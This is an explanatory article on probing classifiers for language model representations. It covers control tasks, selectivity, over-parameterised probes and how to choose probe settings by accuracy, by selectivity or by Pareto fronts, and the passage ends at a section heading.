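# Choosing a probe's settings by selectivity: over-parameterised probes, control tasks and inflated scores

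## Probes, control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal states of a neural network. If the probe predicts well, the internal states presumably carry information about that property. But a large enough probe can learn the task by itself, so since 2019 researchers have often also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which the labels are random. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

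*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. Its first standard for probing studies is to report a control-task baseline.

### Representations and the probes that read them

A language model processes a sentence in layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every word. This vector is the word's *representation* at that layer. It also depends on the neighbouring words, so "back" has different representations in "senators back the bill" and "a building in the back". Linguists call a word in the abstract a *type* and each occurrence of it a *token*, so these are two tokens of one type.

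To probe a model, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it, stores the representations from one layer and trains a classifier (the probe) on them while the model stays frozen. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov points out that the probe's score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe and the probe's training data. Only the first two relate to what the model learned.

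The simplest probe is linear. For a representation $h$ and a set of $K$ possible labels, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per label. Multiplying a row by $h$ and adding that label's entry in $b$ gives the label a score, and the softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

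*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Softmax maps them to the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01, and the classifier outputs the fifth label.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the $b$ terms for brevity, the formula is

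$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero. That small nonlinearity matters a good deal. A linear probe can only add up evidence for each label, whereas an MLP can respond to combinations of features, and with many hidden units it can respond to very many of them. It also has far more weights to fit. For a representation of 1,000 numbers and 45 labels, a linear probe has about 45,000 adjustable numbers. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has a little over a million.

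### Settings and data splits

Training finds a probe's weights, but the researcher has to choose the number of hidden units beforehand. A choice of this kind is called a *hyperparameter*, or setting. Other settings include weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and the number of training steps. The layer to probe is a similar choice.

Machine-learning researchers divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit a probe's weights on the *training set*. To choose its settings, they train a probe with each combination of settings they want to compare, score them all on the *development set* and keep the best. They then score the chosen probe once on the *test set*, to estimate how well it does on data that influenced neither its weights nor its settings.

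### What high accuracy can mean

The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence a tag such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists tagged by hand, uses 45 tags. Suppose a probe on some layer of a language model tags 97% of words correctly. Belinkov reports that researchers have concluded from such scores that the representation is of good quality, or that the information in it is "readable" or "extractable", often without defining these terms.

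Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address an ambiguity in probing results. When a probe predicts parts of speech from a representation, the representation may encode them, or the probe may have learned part-of-speech tagging itself. They note that if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task given enough labelled examples. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses a camera as an analogy. One can train a network to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned image classification.

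Memorisation is a practical concern in part-of-speech tagging because a classifier can get most tags right by memorising words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, report that 86% of the word types in the Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text take only one tag. The ambiguous words are common and make up 55% of the running text, but most of them take one tag much more often than any other. A tagger that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag scores about 92%, while the best systems and people both score about 97%. A probe could therefore reach about 92% on a representation that preserved the identity of each word but no information about grammar.

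The blog post also gives a toy example in which a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model represents every word with one of only two symbols. No probe can recover all three classes from two symbols, and its errors show that the model does not distinguish R from S. If the representation also encodes each word's identity, as it does in real models, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises, and the evidence that the model does not distinguish them disappears.

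Barez and colleagues describe the same ambiguity as the difference between a property that is encoded in a representation and one that is merely computable from it. An older safeguard, comparing the model with an untrained one, does not resolve this ambiguity, because it measures what the model's training added but not how much the probe could have done on its own.

### Building the control task

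Hewitt and Liang's answer was to measure the memorising directly, with a task that a probe can solve in no other way. For part-of-speech tagging, the construction goes like this:

1. Take the sentences of the real task, with the same 45 tags as possible labels.
2. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, independently of all the other types.
3. Give every token of that type the tag it drew, regardless of context. If "back" draws the tag for cardinal numbers, then every "back" in the corpus is now a cardinal number.
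4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the same representations with these new labels, and measure its accuracy on sentences kept out of training.

In step 2, Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to how often each occurs in the real data, rather than giving all 45 an equal chance. They add that the exact distribution is not crucial.

A control task needs two properties, which Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Randomness guarantees that the representation cannot already encode the answer, because the tags are drawn after the language model has finished training and follow no pattern in the language that it could have learned. If the tags followed a meaningful rule, such as word length, the representation might already encode them, and a high score on the control task would be as ambiguous as a high score on the real task.

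Structure means that every token of a word type gets the same tag, which gives the probe something to learn. If each token got a new random tag instead, a large probe might fit the training labels by memorising them, but they would carry no information about the labels on new sentences. Every probe would score at chance there, so the control could not distinguish large probes from small ones. With one tag per type, a probe can succeed on new sentences if it can identify the word from its vector and has memorised that word's tag. Control accuracy measures how well the probe does both.

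Even a perfect memoriser cannot always reach 100%. Some words in the evaluation sentences never occurred in training, and since each type's tag is an independent draw, nothing the probe learned about other words helps with these. If $s$ is the share of evaluation tokens whose types occurred in training, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, then

$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1 - s)\,c$$

With 95% of tokens familiar and guesses right one time in ten, the ceiling is 95.5%.

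The ceiling therefore depends as much on the data split as on the probe. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used splits at both extremes in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which probed the Pythia language models at 19 points during their training. In their tagging tasks, the training and test sentences share word types, so a control probe can score high by memorising. They also trained probes to predict the frequency of a word or short sequence of words, using a split in which no word or sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. With $s$ at zero, the control probes could not generalise and scored worse than always guessing the average.

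### Selectivity

Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The two terms in selectivity come from separately trained probes. Both probes use the same representation and design, and normally the same settings, but they share no weights. Strictly, selectivity therefore describes a kind of probe on a given representation, not any single trained classifier.

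An invented example shows what the subtraction adds. The language has five word types and three tags, and the evaluation set has four tokens of each word. All five words occurred in training, in the same proportions, so the control ceiling is 100%. The representation groups tokens into three clusters (determiner-like, noun-like and verb-like), but wrongly puts one token of "dog" among the verbs. It also weakly encodes which word each token is.

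The small probe can only tell the three clusters apart, so it has to give everything in a cluster the same tag. The large probe can also pick up the faint trace. For simplicity, we assume it uses only that trace to identify the word, then outputs the tag that word had most often in training. The table shows how many tokens out of four each probe tags correctly.

| Word type | Real tag | Control tag | Large probe, real | Large probe, control | Small probe, real | Small probe, control |
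|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dog | noun | verb | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| cat | noun | determiner | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| sleeps | verb | verb | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| back | noun (3 tokens), verb (1 token) | noun | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total of 20** | | | **19** | **20** | **19** | **13** |

Both probes score 95% on the real task, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. On the control task, the large probe gets everything right. The small probe can output only one tag for the noun cluster, where "dog", "cat" and most tokens of "back" now need three different tags. It does best by choosing the tag for "cat", and scores 65%. Its selectivity is 95 − 65 = 30 percentage points, while the large probe's is 95 − 100 = −5. The small probe's accuracy on the real task therefore gives some information about how the representation groups words, whereas the large probe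 would have scored 95% even without the clusters.

Selectivity is negative in this example because the large probe does better on the random tags, which never change with context, than on the real tags, which do change for a word like "back". Wang and colleagues also found negative selectivity when they probed for the distance between a word and the word it grammatically depends on. It was negative at every point in the models' training. Word identity is easy to read from the representations, and that distance depends more on the sentence than on the word.

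Hewitt and Liang found that real probes, like the invented pair, can have nearly equal tagging accuracy but very different control accuracies. Their control task detects one particular shortcut, memorising a label for each word type. It suits properties of individual words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences.

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to hand-pick a setting for each kind of probe, and they reported their accuracies on the development set. This turns a diagnostic into an optimisation target. It raises the questions of whether choosing this way finds better probes and how far anyone can trust the selectivity of the chosen probe.

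## When a probe counts as over-parameterised

Choosing a probe's size carefully matters only if common sizes are larger than the task requires, and Hewitt and Liang found that they were. They called a probe over-parameterised if its capacity could be cut heavily with little loss of accuracy on the real task. Capacity here means the range of labellings a probe can learn. Removing hidden units reduces it, but so can penalising large weights or stopping training early, which leave the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) unchanged.

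In machine learning generally, "over-parameterised" usually means that a model has more parameters than training examples, which can conflict with the meaning used for probes. Bies, Mott and Warner (2015), in *English News Text Treebank*, count 1,203,648 words in 49,191 sentences in a revised edition of the Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, or about 24.5 words per sentence. At that rate, the 39,832 sentences in Hewitt and Liang's training set contain roughly 975,000 words. A linear tagging probe with some 46,000 parameters therefore has about 21 training examples per parameter, and is far from over-parameterised in the general sense. Yet Hewitt and Liang could remove three quarters of those parameters and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

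### The 2019 sweep

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, because earlier work had found that layer the most useful across a wide range of tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one hidden layer (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2).

They also used a harder task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "senators back the bill", both "senators" and "bill" depend on "back", while "the" depends on "bill". Here a *bilinear* probe takes the place of the linear one. To find the word that word $i$ depends on, it gives every word $j$ in the sentence a score,

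$$\text{score}(j) = h_j^\top A\, h_i$$

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The MLP probes compute the score from the two vectors joined end to end. In the control task for dependency edges, each word type draws one of three rules at random: its tokens attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

Starting from default settings, Hewitt and Liang varied five constraints:

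| Constraint | Default | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (linear, bilinear) or hidden units per layer (MLPs) | 1,000 | 2, 4, 10, 45 for tagging; 5, 10, 50, 100 for edges |
| Dropout probability | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Maximum training steps | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

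Limiting a matrix to rank 10 means writing it as the product of two thin matrices, so that the probe reduces the representation to ten numbers before computing the label scores. A linear probe for 45 tags cannot exceed rank 45, so the default rank limit of 1,000 has no effect on it.

The next table gives accuracy on the real task in per cent, followed by selectivity in percentage points. The last column is for Hewitt and Liang's hand-picked settings, and all scores come from the development set.

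| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 (rank 10) |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 (10 units) |
| Tagging, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 (10 units) |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 (weight decay 0.01) |
| Edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 (weight decay 0.1) |
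| Edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 (50 units) |

(The running text of the paper gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that is the value with dropout. The accuracies, 89.0% and 82.4%, differ by 6.6.)

In tagging, cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, but lowered its accuracy on control tags from 92.8% to 80.6%. The other 990 units did almost nothing for tagging, but they let the probe memorise the random tags of another 12% of the words in the text. Even the linear probe had more capacity than it needed for tagging. Limiting it to rank 10 lowered its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0% and hardly changed its tagging accuracy.

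The results for dependency edges are less clear. Weight decay raised the bilinear probe's accuracy by two points but lowered MLP-1's by 1.8. Hewitt and Liang set no threshold for how small a loss of accuracy has to be. They also list the default bilinear probe on this layer at 89.0% in one table and 89.7% in another, without explaining the difference, so a change of less than a point may only reflect a separate training run.

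The other constraints had mixed effects:

- **Fewer training sentences** raised selectivity for tagging, but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tasks than to learn the control task. There is also a simpler reason for control accuracy to fall. In 400 sentences, or roughly 10,000 words, many of the evaluation words never occur, and this lowers the ceiling on control accuracy for a probe of any size.
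- **Weight decay** could produce accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges, but only at the right strength, and there was no obvious way to know that strength in advance.
- **Early stopping** made little difference to the selectivity of tagging probes, though it did help MLPs on dependency edges.

No constraint worked across a broad range of values. Hewitt and Liang concluded that finding a selective MLP takes a search, whereas linear and bilinear probes are relatively selective without one.

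### Why dropout did not reliably help

Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes in 2019. At each training step, it sets a random subset of a layer's inputs to zero, so the probe cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. People usually use it to narrow the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data.

With dropout of 0.4, both tagging MLPs became slightly more accurate on real tags but improved more on random ones, so their selectivity fell. Control accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% for MLP-1 and from 93.2% to 94.1% for MLP-2. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes the general point that regularising a probe to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy does not encourage selectivity.

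The design of the control task suggests a mechanism, though Hewitt and Liang do not give one. When a probe memorises accidental details of individual training examples, its test accuracy falls below its training accuracy because those details do not recur in new sentences. Dropout helps narrow this gap. But memorised control tags stay correct in new sentences, so they create no such gap.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) contains a good example of memorising that creates a gap between training and test scores. Of its MLP probes, which had 1,024 hidden units, 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples, but 426 of those collapsed on test data. Ordinary test accuracy already exposes this, although the paper describes it as exactly what the control task was designed to detect. Researchers need control tasks to detect memorising that also raises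 test scores.

This account is incomplete, because dropout did help some probes. It raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7, more than twice what the hand-picked bilinear setting achieved. One possible reason is that an MLP with 1,000 hidden units can store the same association between a word and its tag in many units, so it loses little when some of them drop out. A linear probe has no spare units, and when dropout removes some of its inputs at random, it does best with small weights spread over many inputs, much as it would under weight decay. This may make it harder for the probe to single out individual words. The 2019 experiments do not test this explanation.

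A narrow hidden layer restricts the probe more directly. With ten hidden units, everything the probe uses has to pass through ten numbers. These can carry the broad groupings that real tags follow, but have little room to encode arbitrary tags for thousands of words. The ten-unit probe still gets 80.6% of control tags right, probably because a few hundred common words make up much of any text.

### Parameter counts do not rank probes

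Among tagging probes of the same kind in the table, the smaller ones are more selective. The 2019 results show that the number of parameters does not predict selectivity across kinds, so comparing probes of different kinds requires a control task.

An ELMo vector has 1,024 numbers, so the weights and constants (the entries of $b$) of a full linear probe for 45 tags come to:

$$45 \times 1{,}024 + 45 = 46{,}125$$

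An MLP-1 probe with $m$ hidden units has $1{,}024m$ weights and $m$ constants in its first layer, and $45m$ weights and 45 constants in its second:

$$1{,}024m + m + 45m + 45 = 1{,}070m + 45$$

With 10 hidden units, that makes 10,745 parameters, less than a quarter of the linear probe's total. Yet the linear probe has a selectivity of 26.0 and the ten-unit MLP only 16.6. (One sentence in Hewitt and Liang's paper gives the chosen MLP 45 hidden units, while the caption to their results and the blog post both give 10. With 45 units the MLP would have 48,195 parameters, slightly more than the linear probe.)

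The rank-10 linear probe allows a closer comparison with the ten-unit MLP. It has $10 \times (1{,}024 + 45) + 45 = 10{,}735$ parameters, ten fewer than the MLP. Both probes reduce the representation to ten numbers, and the only other difference is that the MLP then replaces the negative ones with zero. This nonlinear step raises accuracy on real tags by 0.2 points, from 97.0% to 97.2%. It raises accuracy on control tags, which the probe has to memorise, by 16.6 points, from 64.0% to 80.6%.

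Comparing the number of parameters with the number of training examples does not show whether a probe is over-parameterised either. The default MLP-1 has 1,070,045 parameters, slightly more than the estimated 975,000 training words. With 300 hidden units it would have about 321,000 parameters, far fewer than the number of training words. Hewitt and Liang regard both sizes as over-parameterised, since a probe with ten hidden units tags almost as well.

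### Evidence for larger probes

MLPs were the most accurate probes on dependency edges. Even among the hand-picked settings, MLP-2 scored 92.8% and the bilinear probe 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo encodes some syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract. They accept that a researcher might choose an MLP in such cases and then tune it for selectivity.

When reducing a probe's capacity lowers its accuracy, the probe may have lost the ability to read something complicated from the representation, or it may have lost room to memorise words that helped it with the real task. The test for over-parameterisation cannot distinguish these causes. MLP-2 also did better than the bilinear probe on the control task, by 89.8% to 83.1%, so some of its advantage on real edges could come from memorising.

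Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, later tried more than 10,000 configurations of tagging probes on multilingual BERT, a transformer model from 2018. Smaller probes were generally more selective, but probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than probes with none. A little weight decay helped, while stopping before 24,000 training steps could make probes worse. Probes with fewer parameters were not always more selective on FastText either, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context.

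The 2019 and 2020 sweeps used different language models, texts and tag sets, so it is hard to say why a hidden layer helped in one and not in the other. For example, a linear probe for 17 English tags is much smaller than one for 45. But 40 to 80 units is still a small fraction of the 1,000 that Hewitt and Liang used by default. Zhu and Rudzicz found that adding units and layers beyond that did not necessarily improve the results.

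### Probes on newer language models

ELMo and multilingual BERT are now mainly of historical interest. Studies of newer models have tended to use one or two fixed probe sizes, and some of these probes are as large as the 2019 defaults. The MLP probes in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) read the final state of the language model Qwen3.5-9B. Each has only 256 hidden units but 1,049,089 parameters, because the model's vectors are 4,096 numbers long. The linear probes in the same study have 4,097 parameters each.

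Other researchers cite the 2019 results to justify choosing linear probes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, describes its single linear layer as having the lowest possible capacity for memorising. That goes too far, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right, and limiting its rank lowered that figure. The study's data split is a better safeguard, since it keeps the words in the training set out of the test set.

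In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) reduced the capacity of linear probes on newer models. The probes detected whether a short text expresses a concept such as ambition. To shrink them, the researchers first used principal component analysis to compress the representation to its main directions of variation. On layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe scored 91% with all 4,096 parameters, 80% with 80 parameters and 74% with 20. On the last layer, the corresponding scores were 92%, 88% and 73%.

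Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that limiting the probe's size does not significantly affect its performance, but a loss of 11 points on layer 15 is large by the standard of the 2019 tagging results. This loss does not show that the probe needed all its capacity. The compression keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, whether or not they relate to ambition, so it may discard relevant information before the vectors reach the probe. Hewitt and Liang's rank limit avoids this problem because training finds the ten directions that are most useful for the task.

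They also trained probes on randomly labelled texts and tested them on the true labels, where accuracy dropped to about 50%. This is a useful check for errors in the procedure, but it does not measure capacity, because random labels contain nothing that could help a probe of any size predict the true ones, so all would score about 50%.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) has the broadest comparison that includes selectivity. Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a 64-unit MLP on each layer of 25 models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One task was to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Halfway through the Llama model, the linear probe scored 97.4% on English inflection with a selectivity of 48.2, while the MLP scored 97.7% with a selectivity of 41.4.

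The linear probe was usually more selective than the MLP. But at the same depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP had a selectivity of 64.7 on English inflection and the linear probe 58.9. In Turkish, the MLP was more selective for several model families, especially when the task was to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked").

Extra capacity also raises accuracy and lowers selectivity when the task is predicting the base form of English words. Halfway through the Llama model, the linear probe's accuracy was 79.6% and the MLP's was 85.7%. Replacing the MLP with the linear probe therefore lowers accuracy by about six points, so this cut does not show that the MLP is over-parameterised. But the MLP's control accuracy was about 13 points higher, so its selectivity was only 7.9, compared with 14.6 for the linear probe. A researcher choosing by selectivity would therefore take the linear probe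 despite its lower accuracy.

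## Choosing settings by accuracy, by selectivity or by both

Researchers who compare several layers or settings often keep the one that predicts best. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), a study of detecting misinformation from a language model's internal states, trains a probe on every layer and keeps the layer with the highest accuracy on validation (development) data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses AUROC to choose among 32 layers when detecting deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

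Choosing a probe's settings by accuracy makes sense if the probe will be used as a detector, because a detector is useful if it predicts well on new inputs, however it does so. Researchers disagree about whether this approach also makes sense when the goal is to learn what a representation encodes.

### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however large it is. Their argument has four steps:

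1. The aim of probing is to estimate how much information a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech. The natural measure is mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. Here $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.
2. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but every probe gives an upper limit on it. This limit is the probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. It follows that $I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$.
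3. The better the probe predicts, the lower its cross-entropy, and the closer this lower bound comes to the true amount of information.
4. A researcher should therefore take the probe that predicts best, and has no reason to restrict its size artificially.

In English part-of-speech tagging, for example, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of the tags, $H(T)$, at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The representation therefore contains at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A worse probe with a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits would give a lower bound of 3.21 bits, which is also true but less informative.

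Steps 2 and 3 are mathematical facts about cross-entropy on new data, for which accuracy is only a rough substitute. A prediction counts as accurate whether the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 51% or 99%. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with random settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on test data.

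The dispute is about step 1, which has an awkward consequence that Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how predictable parts of speech are in the language and would reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people who prefer simple probes may be interested in how *easily* one can extract the information. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one.

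Even when Pimentel and colleagues use the best of 50 probes, their measurements depend on how hard the information is to learn to extract, as well as on how much is there. In theory, BERT's vector for a word in context cannot contain less information about the word's tag than a fixed vector for that word. Yet in Basque, the best probe on BERT did 0.06 bits worse than the best probe on FastText's fixed vectors, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

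They also object that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, especially of words, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for it. This is a fair point about language, but it does not resolve the ambiguity that control tasks address. A probe that memorises which words are nouns learns this from its own training labels, whether or not the language model had learned anything similar.

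### Small differences in accuracy, large differences in selectivity

The practical objection to choosing by accuracy is that the most accurate settings often differ little in accuracy but several-fold in selectivity. In Hewitt and Liang's main results, the most accurate of the nine tagging probes is the MLP-1 with dropout. It is half a point more accurate than the rank-10 linear probe but has only an eighth of the selectivity.

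Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment using ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the first layer of ELMo, the probes' test accuracies on real tags were all between 97.5% and 97.8%. Accuracy on control tags ranged from 82.0% to 92.7%, so selectivity ranged from 5.0 to 15.6. The most accurate probe had a selectivity of only 5.7.

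Differences in accuracy this small can also be due to chance. The development set has 40,117 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 40 words. Voita and Titov found that changing the random seed, which sets a probe's initial weights, could change which of two layers scored higher. With one seed the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%, and with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%.

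Pimentel and colleagues do not regard low selectivity as a fault, and none of this refutes them. But if several probes predict almost equally well, they also give similar estimates of the information present, so a researcher who also cares about selectivity can choose a more selective probe with little effect on the estimate.

### Why selectivity alone can choose a bad probe

Suppose a tagging probe scores 97% on the real task and 64% on the control task, and a researcher then weakens it until it scores 80% and 40%. (These numbers are invented, though the first pair is close to the rank-10 linear probe's.) Selectivity rises from 33 to 40, so choosing by selectivity alone would favour the weakened probe. But that probe makes almost seven times as many errors on the real task, and its accuracy is below the 92% that a tagger gets by giving each word its most frequent tag.

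Selectivity gives equal weight to real accuracy and control accuracy, so a restriction that lowers real accuracy by 17 points and control accuracy by 24 raises selectivity by 7. As a probe shrinks, its selectivity keeps rising for as long as control accuracy falls faster than real accuracy, and this can continue well after the probe has stopped tagging properly. The rise eventually ends, because a probe so small that it gives every word the same common tag scores about equally badly on both tasks, so its selectivity is near zero.

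The dependency-edge results are a milder case. The bilinear probe with dropout is the most selective of the nine probes, but it is 4.3 points less accurate than the best MLP-2. A researcher who chooses a probe by selectivity alone could therefore miss syntactic information that only the larger probe can extract.

Selectivity adds nothing to a comparison when control accuracy is the same for every candidate, because subtracting it cannot change their order. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used a control task with four random labels, on which the probes stayed near chance. Between two points in one model, average accuracy on one group of tasks rose by 26.71 points and selectivity by 26.70. Selectivity also made little difference when Wang and colleagues compared stages of a language model's training, because their control scores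 changed very little. They had sorted 12 tasks into three groups by the order in which two events occurred during training, and replacing selectivity with the raw probe score changed the size of each group by at most one task.

### Ways of combining accuracy and selectivity

There are several simple ways to stop a crippled probe from winning. A researcher can set an accuracy floor and take the most selective probe above it, or can consider only probes within some tolerance of the best accuracy. A third option is a weighted sum:

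$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \lambda \cdot \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this score is accuracy, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is selectivity. In the invented example, the 97% probe scores higher than the crippled one for any $\lambda$ below 17/24, or about 0.71.

The table applies each rule to the nine probes per task in Hewitt and Liang's main results. Each entry gives the winning probe, its accuracy in per cent and its selectivity in percentage points.

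| Rule | Tagging | Dependency edges |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | MLP-1, dropout: 97.5 / 4.1 | MLP-2, dropout: 94.7 / 1.3 |
| Highest selectivity | Linear, rank 10: 97.0 / 33.0 | Bilinear, dropout: 90.4 / 16.7 |
| Highest selectivity with accuracy of at least 92% | Linear, rank 10: 97.0 / 33.0 | MLP-2, 50 units: 92.8 / 3.0 |
| Highest selectivity within 1 point of the best accuracy | Linear, rank 10: 97.0 / 33.0 | MLP-2, default: 93.9 / 1.9 |
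| Weighted sum with λ = 0.1 | Linear, rank 10: 97.0 / 33.0 | MLP-2, dropout: 94.7 / 1.3 |

For tagging, every rule that takes control accuracy into account selects the rank-10 linear probe, because that probe loses so little accuracy. The five rules select four different probes for dependency edges.

The exact numbers in the rules also matter. Lowering the accuracy floor for edges from 92% to 90% changes the winner from an MLP-2 with a selectivity of 3.0 to the bilinear probe, with 16.7. A floor has to suit the task, since 92% is a poor score for tagging but a good one for edges. A tolerance adapts to the task but depends on which probes are compared. Adding one very large probe can raise the best accuracy and so exclude a smaller probe that would otherwise have won.

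A weighted sum can also limit which probes get chosen. For dependency edges, the MLP-2 with dropout scores highest for any $\lambda$ below about 0.22, and the bilinear probe with dropout scores highest for any $\lambda$ above it. No weight selects an intermediate probe, even though some of these offer reasonable compromises.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, propose keeping all the reasonable compromises. They call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and the set of such probes is the Pareto front. If control accuracy serves as the measure of complexity, five of the nine edge probes are on the front:

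| Probe | Accuracy on real edges (%) | Accuracy on control edges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 |
| Bilinear, weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 |
| MLP-2, 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| MLP-2, default | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| MLP-2, dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 |

We can rule out the other four probes without deciding how to weigh accuracy against selectivity. For instance, the default MLP-1 is less accurate than the default MLP-2 and better at memorising.

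Pimentel and colleagues measured a probe's complexity without using control accuracy. One of their measures was the nuclear norm of a linear probe's weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly reflects the matrix's size. Another was how well a probe could fit its training data after they shuffled the labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled labels token by token and scored the probe on the training set, so this measure shows how well a probe memorises individual examples rather than word types.

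They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the sole criterion for choosing a probe. Maximising accuracy alone amounts to building the best possible tagger, and minimising complexity alone favours one-hot vectors, which encode only a word's identity. When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot and FastText vectors beat BERT at every level for tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

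The one-hot result also shows that how complex a probe appears depends on the measure used. A linear probe on one-hot vectors can have small weights, but if its rank is unrestricted, it can easily learn any tag for any word it has seen. Control accuracy would therefore reveal this capacity to memorise, while the nuclear norm does not.

To compare representations, Pimentel and colleagues summarise each front by its hypervolume, which with two criteria is the area under the front. On the harder task of predicting a sentence's whole dependency tree, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57 and FastText's was 0.40. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without also showing the front. A front shows the possible compromises, but a researcher who needs a single probe still has to choose a point on it.

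### Description length

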